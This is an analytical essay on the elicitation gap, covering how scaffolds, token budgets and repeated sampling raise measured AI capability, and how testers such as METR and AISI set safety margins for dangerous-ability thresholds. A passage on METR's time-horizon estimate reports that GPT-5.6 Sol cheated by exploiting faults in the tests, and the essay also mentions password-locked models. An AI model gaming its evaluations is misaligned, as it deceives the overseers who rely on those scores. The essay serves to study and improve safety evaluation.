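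A correct answer at very large *k*, the number of attempts, is weak evidence of ability because guessing also succeeds eventually. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would find the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. On a four-option question, ten random guesses would include the right answer about 94% of the time.

The verifier's contribution also grows with *k*. Picking out a correct answer that appears with probability *p* takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits of information. If *p* is one in a thousand, that is about 10 bits, which is enough to specify any whole number from 0 to 999. If the answer is such a number, the verifier has effectively supplied it. But 10 bits are a small part of a page-long proof, and even 10,000 attempts allow the verifier to add only about 13. A proof that passes a formal checker after a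 thousand attempts is therefore much better evidence that the model has some ability in the subject than a short numerical answer found the same way.

Some replies to Yue and colleagues address this problem. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by another model, and found that the trained models kept an advantage. *ProRL* (2025) reports that after much longer reinforcement learning, the model solved some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt. This would be evidence of a new ability, although no finite number of failures can prove that the original model had zero probability of solving them.

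*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) supports the other side with a method that needs no training and no verifier. On some tests, it came close to the single-attempt score of a model trained with reinforcement learning. The method samples from the original model but strongly favours replies the model already considers probable. For example, if a right reply has probability 0.4 and two wrong ones have 0.3 each, raising these numbers to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the right reply a probability of 0.61. If the right reply starts at 0.3 and one of the wrong ones at 0.4, the right reply falls to 0.19. The method therefore helps only where the model already tends to prefer good solutions, so its gains are fairly strong evidence of revealed ability.

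Both sides may be right about different amounts of training. The small updates in Morris and colleagues' experiments suggest that modest gains in mathematics need little new information, but they don't rule out that longer training on harder problems could add more.

### Scaffolds written by another model

A scaffold can hold much more outside knowledge than a tiny adapter. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked other models to write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks were four sets of questions about what characters in a story believe or want, given what they have seen. The model writing the scaffold received 195 questions with answers and could test and revise its program before a final run on all 3,900. The final set appears to include the original 195, but scores on those were only about 2 points higher on average, so the overlap can hardly explain the gains.

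GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% with a plain prompt. Across 57 runs in scaffolds written by different authors, it averaged 76.3%, a gain of 27.5 points, and every run beat the plain prompt. In the best scaffold, written by GPT-5.5, it scored 91.2%.

In many runs, the scaffold did much of the reasoning. Qian and colleagues measured the share of questions that code or fixed rules answered without calling GPT-5.4-mini. This share averaged 60% across 18 runs. The table shows six of these runs.

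| Author of the scaffold | Answered by code or rules alone | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra-high effort | 100% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.5 (best run) | 86% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini itself | 75% | 74.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, medium effort | 10% | 66.4% |

In the first run, GPT-5.4-mini answered none of the questions, so the 87.9% measures only how good Opus's program was. In the best run, it answered about 550 of the 3,900 questions. That run's program had 1,288 lines, or roughly 400,000 bits at 40 characters per line. This is more than 250 times the size of the 100-parameter update, and easily enough to contain a solution method for each type of question.

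Such programs work because some of the questions follow templates. In BigToM, one of the four sets, the answer often depends only on whether a character saw something change, and code answered about 94% of the questions. In MuMA-ToM, which has more free-form dialogue, it answered about 36%.

Across the 18 runs, accuracy rose with the share of questions that code answered (a correlation of 0.72). This doesn't prove that moving work into code raised accuracy, because the strongest scaffold authors may also have written better prompts. A scaffold could also score well without answering most questions in code. Sonnet's reached 87% while leaving more than half of them to GPT-5.4-mini.

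Some of the gain looks like revealed ability. On MMToM-QA, where each question has two options, GPT-5.4-mini scored 41.2% with the plain prompt, clearly below the 50% or so expected from guessing. Something systematic was probably wrong, such as answers that the scoring program couldn't read or confusion between "most likely" and "least likely". Most scaffolds handled negative wording separately, and all 57 enforced an answer format, so there is no comparison group to show how much enforcing the format contributed.

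Qian and colleagues argue that scaffolding mainly brings out ability the model already has. They cite a correlation of 0.75 between the gain on each test and the room for improvement. This is weak support, because a scaffold that ignored the model and scored 90% on every test would produce an even stronger correlation. Its gain on each test would be 90% minus the model's original score, so the gains would be largest where the original scores were lowest.

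In the most informative comparison, GPT-5.4-mini wrote its own scaffold. This raised its score by an average of 19.3 points over six runs, compared with 38.7 points for scaffolds written by GPT-5.5. About half of the gain from GPT-5.5's scaffolds was therefore possible without a stronger author. But GPT-5.4-mini had Python, and 195 answered questions to learn from, so the 19.3 points can't be credited to it alone. While writing the scaffold, it also worked at its highest reasoning effort and could test its ideas, which the plain prompt didn't allow.

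### Controls that would separate the sources

Each of these designs leaves at least one explanation open, but a few further runs could narrow them down:

| Control | How to read the result |
|---|---|
| Run the finished scaffold with a much weaker core model, or with random answers in place of the model's | Any score above the weaker model's own, or above chance, is mostly imported |
| Have the core model write its own scaffold from the same materials | The shortfall against a stronger author's scaffold is imported from that author |
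| Remove the tools and answered examples but keep the same sequence of calls | A gain that remains is revealed or composed |
| Give a single call the best general prompt and as many tokens as the scaffold uses | If the single call does as well, the ability was revealed; if it fails, the ability was probably composed |
| Apply the same training or prompt to a model that lacks the ability | An equal gain points to teaching or to a simple fix in format |

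The first control, running a much weaker model in the same scaffold, takes little effort and would have been especially useful for the scaffolds that Qian and colleagues studied. Suppose a model scores 40% alone and 85% in a scaffold, while a much weaker model scores 10% alone and 80% in the same scaffold. Using the better model then adds only 5 points to the final score, so its 45-point gain from the scaffold is poor evidence of what the model itself can do.

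The single-call control fails when the token limit is too small for the scaffold's work, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro on Olympiad proofs. Such a failure shows that the system needed several calls under that limit, but a later model with a larger limit might do the same work in one call.

Even a full set of controls won't always show how much each component contributed to a gain. In the ARC-AGI-3 maze game M0R0, the agent won by writing a search program and running it in Python. Python would have been useless to a model that couldn't write the program, and the model probably couldn't have searched thousands of positions reliably without Python. Removing either Python or the model's ability to write the program could eliminate most of the gain, so adding the two losses would count much of it twice.

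## Pooled estimates: how large the gain is and whether it shrinks

Researchers have also tried to combine results from many models and benchmarks to estimate how much scaffolds and similar additions help in general. This requires a single unit of progress, because ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a set of software bugs are not the same amount. The pooled results also bear on the common argument that scaffolds are temporary because each new generation of models can do by itself what the last one needed a scaffold to do.

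### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted each gain into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Suppose a developer uses compute *C* to train a model, which then reaches a certain score with the help of some enhancement. If a model of the same family would need compute *C*′ to reach that score without the enhancement, then

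compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

Davidson and colleagues estimated the ratio from published results, without running their own experiments, in one of two ways. Sometimes a small model with the enhancement beat a larger model without it, which gives a lower bound. For example, on school-level word problems, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each problem and a specially trained verifier picked one. This did better than a 175-billion-parameter version without a verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the ratio is more than about 26.

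The other way is to assume that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. If that number is 8, an enhancement worth 6 points is equivalent to using 10^(6/8), or about 5.6, times the compute. Davidson and colleagues applied this to a verifier trained on human judgements of each step in a solution, rather than only on whether the final answer was right. The verifier improved the score by 8 points. A model with 200 times the compute had gained 20 points, so the verifier was equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute.

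They sorted the enhancements into five types. The table gives one example of each.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | more than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; about 1 (no gain) on translation | unchanged |
| Prompting | chain-of-thought | about 9 on several benchmarks | up to 10 times |
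| Scaffolding | LATS, a tree search over candidate solutions | more than 10 on short programming tasks | about 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | a trained verifier that rates 100 solutions | more than 26 on word problems | about 200 times |
| Data | further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science, more than 67 on mathematics | unchanged |

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Epoch AI, whose researchers took part in the study, gave the range as 5 to 20 times in its headline and 5 to 30 times in the text below. When an enhancement needed extra training, that usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

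This range is mostly not an estimate of what scaffolds add, though it is often taken as one. Only two of the five examples in the table, chain-of-thought and LATS, involve no new training. Davidson and colleagues based the LATS estimate on a comparison in which GPT-3.5 inside the scaffold beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt, and they relied on outside guesses of how much compute each model had used. LATS also made about 80 times as many calls, so repeated sampling with the same tests might explain much of the gain.

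For most scaffolds, they gave no estimate. If a task requires running code or browsing the web, a bare model can't do it however much compute goes into its training, so *C*′ doesn't exist. They suggested comparing one agent design with another instead, but found little data for this in 2023.

Even where *C*′ exists, a high ratio may only mean that extra training barely raises the benchmark score. In the example above, if tenfold compute added 2 points instead of 8, the same 6-point enhancement would have a gain of 10^3, or 1,000. For one combination of extra training and majority voting, the formula gave a gain of 1.2 million on competition mathematics. Davidson and colleagues called some of these figures implausibly high.

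The published comparisons are also biased, since researchers tend to choose benchmarks that show their method at its best. When Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gain from chain-of-thought with newer models, it was smaller. They also suspected that enhancements overlap, so that two with a gain of 10 each would have a combined gain well below 100. Eli and Joel, who worked with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to extend the estimates into a trend over time, but concluded that they had too little data and that the question needed experiments.

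### A gap measured in months

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared a simple scaffold with the best public ones. The simple scaffold had a command line, a Python session and a file editor, and allowed at most 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with it, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use the same model. The 29-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of how calls are arranged, because top scaffolds also typically use more computation and often include prompts written for the benchmark, such as separate ones for finding the bug and writing a test. The comparison is also between one ordinary scaffold and the best of many public entries.

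Pimpale and colleagues used such results to forecast progress. They fitted a straight line to the ratings that leading models receive when people vote on their replies, and an S-shaped curve to convert those ratings into benchmark scores. They expected models to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 with the best scaffolds and in January 2028 with the simple scaffold. By this estimate, good elicitation was equivalent to 22 months of progress in the models. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the gain was only about six months, probably because people had put much less work into scaffolds for that test.

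Later results test part of the forecast. For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues predicted 54% with simple scaffolds and 87% with the best ones. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists two scores for Claude Opus 4.5, which was available by then: 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, which is even simpler than the forecasters' own scaffold, and 80.9% in Anthropic's scaffold. The simple scaffold's score was much higher than forecast and the best score was somewhat lower, so the gap was about 4 points instead of 33.

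Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for models trained to reason at length before acting. The 76.8% came from a run with extended reasoning, so the model was probably doing at least some of the work that scaffolds did in 2024.

### Larger collections that answer other questions

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested whether a small selection of tasks can replace a full benchmark, using results from eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. In the most relevant test, Ndzomga fitted a formula to agents in all scaffolds but one, then used it to predict the full scores of agents in the remaining scaffold. The predictions put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order but were less reliable for the scores themselves. R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average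 score, was 0.65, compared with 0.90 when Ndzomga left out one agent at a time.

For example, if every agent in a new scaffold scores 10 points lower than the formula predicts, all the predicted scores are wrong but the predicted ranking is still right.

This result concerns the ranking of whole agents, each a model in a particular scaffold. Ndzomga did not test whether a better model stays better in any scaffold, and seven of the eight benchmarks had only two scaffolds. In *ShellBench*, which of two leading models ranked higher depended on the harness. Scaffolds can't fully explain the poor score predictions, because R² fell even further, to 0.54, when Ndzomga divided the agents at random.

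The audit *Frontier Lag* is larger still. David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding, and used a language model to extract details from the full text of 4,766 of them. They measured how far the strongest model in each paper was behind the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. A paper whose strongest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) when Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9) was the best available would be 7.9 points behind.

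In the September 2026 revision, the median paper was 10.45 points behind, down slightly from 10.85 in an earlier version, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. But fewer than one in five papers gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among papers that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The assumed dates may therefore be too late, which would make the models look more outdated than they were, or papers that report dates may also use better models.

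Gringras and Salahshoor call this distance the "publication elicitation gap", but unlike the elicitation gap as defined here, it compares two different models. We can't tell from the audit how much better the tested models would have done in a good scaffold. Nobody can work this out from the papers either, because only 21% of those that tested a model capable of reasoning stated whether reasoning was switched on.

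### Do better models need less scaffolding?

SWE-bench Verified seems to provide strong evidence that the gain from scaffolding shrinks with later models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* collects results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6%, depending on the scaffold. The later models Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%, so the spread appears to have shrunk from 20 points to about 4.

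The second range mixes two models, since Opus 4 scored 73.2% and Opus 4.5 scored 77.6%. The width of the first range depends on a single entry, the 33.6% result. That result dates from June 2024, four months before the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind at least some of the other scores. Without it, the other five scaffolds range from 49.0% to 53.6%, also a spread of about 4 or 5 points.

Following one scaffold across several models is more informative. The next table compares each model's result with mini-SWE-agent to the best result listed for that model. The last column shows the gain as a share of the tasks that failed with mini-SWE-agent.

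| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Best listed result | Gap, in points | Gap as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 | 18% |

The gap shrank by more than half in points but hardly changed as a share of the failures. A scaffold can only raise a score on tasks that the model would otherwise fail, and the stronger models failed fewer tasks. If Opus 4.5 with its best scaffold had solved 23% of the tasks it otherwise failed, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, the gap would still have been only about 5 points. Most of the narrowing is therefore what we would expect as scores approach the maximum, even if scaffolds had remained just as useful.

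The comparison is rough, because three of the four best results come from Anthropic's own unpublished scaffolds and the reasoning settings differ. At medium reasoning effort, Opus 4.5 scored 74.4% in mini-SWE-agent, which would raise the last figure in the table from 18% to 25%. Published scaffolds give more support to the claim. A version of SWE-agent with more tools beat mini-SWE-agent by 10.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the much more elaborate OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by only 0.8 points with Opus 4.5.

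The differences are wide again on harder tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. Its public leaderboard includes 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds. The median difference between a model's best and worst scaffold is 13.6 points, and the difference is at least 10 points for 14 of the 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.8% and 80.6% in two setups on SWE-bench Verified, but from 59.4% to 80.2% on Terminal-Bench. More teams tried scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, which by itself widens the range. Still, the same model looks insensitive to the scaffold on one benchmark and very sensitive on another, so a narrow spread on one benchmark is weak evidence that a model is insensitive in general.

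Terminal-Bench has scores for two scaffolds with both an older and a newer OpenAI model. GPT-5 scored 35.2% in Terminus 2 and 49.6% in Codex CLI, a gap of 14.4 points. GPT-5.2 scored 54.0% and 62.9%, a gap of 8.9 points. As a share of the failures in Terminus 2, the gap fell from 22% to 19%, much as it did with the Claude models on SWE-bench.

These are leaderboard entries, which their developers could tune to the benchmark and run with as many tokens as they liked. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in the Terminus 2 scaffold, with a median of 79,000 input tokens per attempt, and 76.4% in the Meta-Harness scaffold, with a median of 755,000. Part of the difference in scores between scaffolds comes from differences in token use.

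The more controlled tests don't settle the question either. Starace's prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold failed on the harder GAIA questions, and GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available, had gaps of 36 to 80 points on ARC-AGI-3. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tests an old model and newer ones with four scaffolds on simulated customer-service tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 27 points for GPT-4o and 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But there were only 15 tasks, so the two gaps differ by a single task, and the paper estimates the noise in a single run at about 13 points.

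### What a model can absorb

The gains may also shrink because developers now train models in interactive environments to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from mistakes. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* calls this internalization. Chain-of-thought prompting is the clearest precedent. Davidson and colleagues estimated that it improved performance about as much as a ninefold increase in compute, but it would add much less to a model that already reasons by default.

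Training can turn some composed abilities into abilities of a single call. For example, a model can learn to run the tests after every edit, which used to require a rule in the program. But much of what a scaffold imports must still come from outside the model, including the results of tests that haven't been run yet, today's exchange rate, and any record too long for the context window.

A model doesn't always do best in its developer's own harness, even if it was trained to work there. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5 scored highest in OpenAI's Codex CLI, but two newer models scored lowest in their developers' harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code, its lowest result, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had its lowest in Google's Gemini CLI. Claude Code and Gemini CLI are general products, and the scaffolds that beat them may have been designed with the benchmark in mind.

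A stronger model can also get more out of a scaffold. Davidson and colleagues noted that larger models often benefited more from an enhancement, and that small ones struggled to learn to use tools at all. Similarly, Qwen3-8B could barely write the code that the recursive scaffold for long prompts required. For a given task, the gain probably rises as models become able to use the scaffold, then falls as they become able to do the task without it. Because people keep moving on to harder tasks, the average gain across all current benchmarks may not fall even if the gain on each one eventually does.

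### Does a scaffolded score predict the next model?

If models absorb what scaffolds do, today's best scaffolded score should indicate what a later model will score with little help. The record is mixed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified in 2024 with the best public scaffold. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent, nearly 10 points lower. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, reached 64.9% that month or soon after, close to the earlier scaffolded score.

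On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, GPT-4o scored 31.4% in BrowserGym, a general-purpose browser environment, and 54.6% in its best scaffold. The much newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 51.2% in BrowserGym, so the better model still didn't quite make up for the lack of a specialised scaffold.

Results on FrontierMath Tier 4 seem to point the other way. Google's AI co-mathematician scored 48% in May 2026, compared with 19% for its core model. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% by September. The scaffolded score may have been an early sign of what a model would soon do without the scaffold, but these scores alone don't establish that.

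However, the two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI released a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so some of the co-mathematician's answers that were marked wrong could have been correct. The two systems also come from different companies, and nothing suggests that OpenAI trained Astra on the methods of Google's scaffold. The co-mathematician's 48% was also a poor forecast of Astra's 97.6%. Astra may have used Epoch's usual small scaffold, so its score may not be that of a bare model.

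Any pair like this is also hard to interpret because scores on a new benchmark nearly always rise. If bare models improve by 15 points with each release and a good scaffold adds 15 points, every scaffolded score will match the next bare model's score, even if no developer ever looks at a scaffold. Someone who searches past results for matching pairs will find many, and may overlook cases that don't match, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

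A proper test would fix the benchmark, the minimal scaffold and the models in advance, then check whether scaffolded scores improve on a forecast from the bare models' trend. Results on individual tasks would be more revealing. If new models learn to do what scaffolds did for older ones, a new model should be especially good at the tasks that its predecessor solved only with a scaffold. But those tasks may be the easier ones among the predecessor's failures, which any better model would solve first. To rule this out, researchers could run the old model many times without the scaffold, group the tasks that it solved equally rarely, and check within each group whether the new model does better on those that the old model solved with the scaffold.

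## What this means for evaluations that test only the bare model

Success in a test of the bare model is good evidence that the model can do the task, but failure is only weak evidence that it can't. If a system completes a task, anyone with the same model, scaffold and budget can probably complete it too. If it fails, we know only that this setup did not succeed on these attempts.

Even for the setup that was tested, it takes many failed attempts to show that a model is unlikely to complete a dangerous task. If the model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, sixty attempts will all fail about 5% of the time (0.95^60), so sixty failures in a row are only just enough to rule out a 5% success rate at the usual 95% confidence. But someone who can try fifty times and recognise a success will usually succeed at that rate.

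Successes need checking as well, because an agent can exploit a fault in the test. METR (2026) had this problem when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust.

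### Three reasons to test a model

People test models to compare them, to predict how well they will work in practice, and to rule out dangerous abilities, and each purpose needs a different test.

Bare-model tests and small common scaffolds are most useful for comparing models, because a comparison needs the same conditions for every model. If designers tune a scaffold for one model, that model's score partly reflects their work, which spoils the comparison. But a common scaffold can also favour one model, as the *ShellBench* results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 suggest. It is better to publish clearly labelled results from both a common scaffold and each developer's preferred settings, as ARC Prize now does.

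To predict ordinary use, testers should copy the product, including its tools, usual spending limit and usual amount of human help. Heavy elicitation can overstate what most users will get. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter task lengths on real work than benchmark trends suggest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do much worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. These are good reasons not to use a heavily elicited score to forecast productivity, but the score may still be accurate as an estimate of what a determined user could achieve.

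Ruling out danger is the hardest of the three because testers have to estimate the best score a plausible attacker could reach. No test covers every future scaffold, so a claim that a model is safe has to specify the attacker's access, budget and time. Testers then try to elicit the dangerous ability under those conditions and add a safety margin for improvements they didn't find.

### How a safety margin works

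The same test result can lead to different safety decisions, depending on the size of the elicitation gap. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that could complete at least 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, and a model completes 30% in the test. If the elicitation gap is 10 points, the model could reach 40% and doesn't need the safeguards. If the gap is 25 points, it could reach 55% and does need them.

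An average gap can hide this. If gaps of 10 and 25 points are equally likely, the average of 17.5 points puts the model at 47.5%, apparently below the threshold, even though there is an even chance that the model is above it. A cautious company would use a gap near the top of the plausible range.

A gain of a fixed number of points also means different things at different starting scores. An alternative is to measure the change in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Going from 30% to 55% multiplies the odds by about 2.85, and the table applies the same multiplication to other scores.

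| Measured score | After adding 25 points | After multiplying the odds by 2.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 5.5% |
| 30% | 55% | 55% |
| 60% | 85% | 81% |
| 90% | 115% (impossible) | 96% |

Applying a margin to the odds of success avoids predicting scores above 100%, but it is still unreliable when the bare model scores near zero. GPT-5 scored 0% on a set of research questions when the documents did not fit in its context window, and about 91% in a recursive scaffold. Multiplying zero odds by any margin still gives zero, so this method could not have predicted the improvement. When a model scores zero, testers need to find out why it failed before they choose a margin.

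Small differences between success rates near zero also matter if an attacker can try repeatedly. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. With a 1% chance per attempt, this rises to about 63%, although the two models differ by less than one percentage point in a single-attempt test.

When models score near 100% on a test, it can no longer show how much stronger one model is than another, or how much a better scaffold would add. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reached this point with its shorter cybersecurity tasks. AISI also reports very wide upper error bars for two models because they solved nearly all of its longest tasks. A larger margin doesn't solve this problem, so testers need harder tasks.

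### METR's 2024 experiments

In 2024, METR tried to measure such gaps by running agents based on GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing servers, writing small programs and answering research questions. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, and METR had not used the tasks to develop its agents.

In a basic scaffold with only a command line and Python, the original pretrained GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, solved 30%. METR then added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In its strongest scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. This agent solved 38%, but the 8-point improvement was not statistically significant.

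The two gains are close to the 10 and 25 points in the example above, but they have different causes. OpenAI's training changed the weights, so its 25 points don't count toward the elicitation gap for a fixed model. METR's 8 points came from changes around the model, one of which was a trained addition.

The experiment also shows why percentage points are a poor unit for a margin. OpenAI's training multiplied the odds of success by about eight, while METR's work multiplied them by 1.4. If another improvement multiplied the odds by eight for a model that scores 30%, the model's score would rise to 77%, rather than the 55% predicted by adding a 25-point margin.

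METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make an agent dramatically better once its developer has trained it well. This was reasonable for the methods it tried, but METR had neither full access to the weights nor time to test many designs, and it expected substantial room for improvement. The gains it measured may also be exaggerated, because it picked tasks of suitable difficulty for its agents and spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model. Two open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so using a scaffold does not guarantee good elicitation.

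### METR's proposed margin

METR (2024) included a safety margin in an example procedure for testing whether AI systems could cause serious harm on their own. Testers measure a score, adjust it for improvements that might follow, and compare the adjusted score with a danger threshold. The adjustment depends on the decision being made. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights, for example, has to allow for other people's fine-tuning.

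METR proposed measuring ability by task length instead of a simple percentage. It sorted tasks into levels, each covering tasks four times as long as the level below. To calculate the score, testers add up the success rates at all levels to get *L*, then convert this into a horizon in hours:

*H* = 4^*L* / 60

If an agent succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at the first five levels, and on none above, then *L* is 3.34 and the horizon *H* is about 1.7 hours. Adding half a level as a margin doubles the horizon to about 3.4 hours. Scores on this scale are less likely to hit zero or a ceiling because the tasks range from one minute to 256 hours, but a scaffold that helps only with very long tasks could still break the pattern.

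METR suggested, as a very conservative bound, that a model with a measured horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even after a further fourfold scale-up. That bound is now mostly of historical interest. Even the lowest of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 11 hours, although METR used different tasks and a different formula.

In the accompanying elicitation guidelines, METR asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. It recommends checking these declarations later, either by asking another team to beat the score or by comparing the projected score with what agents actually achieve. It also suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model.

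The guidelines cover failures that are easy to fix for one task but may have no fix that works for all tasks, such as an agent checking every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Testers may either correct these failures by hand during the test, or try to fix them on practice tasks and count any that remain. METR acknowledges that its method will overestimate a model if testers excuse too many failures and underestimate it if they miss failures that would be easy to fix.

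### How METR tests models now

METR still separates practice tasks from test tasks. According to its time-horizon page, testers first use a small practice set to choose a scaffold and fix problems unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Afterwards, they look for cheating and check whether the model had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

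Critics often ask why METR mostly uses its own general scaffolds rather than products such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) compared the two kinds of scaffold on two models. With Claude Opus 4.5, ReAct did about as well as Claude Code, which came out ahead in 50.7% of the resamples METR drew from the results to estimate uncertainty. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5% of the resamples, which suggests that Triframe was better but isn't conclusive.

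The products were partly unsuited to the test. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although there was no user. METR also had to rescore some correct answers that its software had rejected for extra spaces or line breaks. To check whether Claude Code needed a larger budget, METR raised it from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the preliminary horizon barely changed. These results support METR's choice of scaffolds for those two models, but they don't rule out a better one.

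METR also sometimes adds a margin for future progress. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extrapolated the time-horizon trend aggressively six months ahead and asked whether a model at that level would be dangerous. If horizons double every four months, six months of progress multiplies them by about 2.8. This method covers expected improvements in both models and scaffolds, but METR warned that it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend. The assessment relied partly on OpenAI's statements about how it had elicited the model's abilities.

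Large gains from scaffolding on coding tests may not carry over to longer and less clear-cut tasks, because a scaffold that depends on automatic checks can help less with them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks that require judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff did not consider any of the model-designed evaluations useful.

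### Scores at different token budgets

AISI recommends plotting the score against the agent's token budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do in that scaffold.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that leading models can complete cybersecurity tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability on a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to about 14 hours. Progress also looks faster at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper.

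Low token limits are especially likely to hide an agent's ability on the hardest tasks. In AISI's and METR's data, agents need more tokens for tasks that take humans longer. Tasks that take a human an hour typically require millions of tokens. A low limit therefore cuts off attempts at the longest tasks while leaving enough tokens for short ones, so testers can mistake running out of tokens for a lack of ability.

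AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the AI security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to a model's score. It gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At the same rate, the model would reach a danger threshold of 50% at about 650 million tokens per attempt.

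AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. If cost grew in proportion to tokens, an attempt with 650 million tokens would cost about $130, which many attackers could afford. A tester who ran 100 tasks five times each at that budget would spend about $65,000. The trend might level off before it reaches 50%, which is a reason to treat the projection as part of the safety margin, not as a measured score.

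An average score also doesn't show how best to use the tokens. Twenty-five attempts with 2 million tokens each use as many tokens as one attempt with 50 million. If the model had a 5% chance of solving each task in a short attempt, 25 attempts would solve about 72% of the tasks. But if it always solved one task in twenty and never solved the others, 25 attempts would still solve only 5%. Testers therefore need results for individual tasks to tell whether an attacker would do better with many short attempts or one long one.

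### Where a larger budget helps

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested how far these findings extend beyond cybersecurity. They ran six models in the same simple scaffold, with compaction and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the highest level typical of published tests.

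| Benchmark | Typical upper budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
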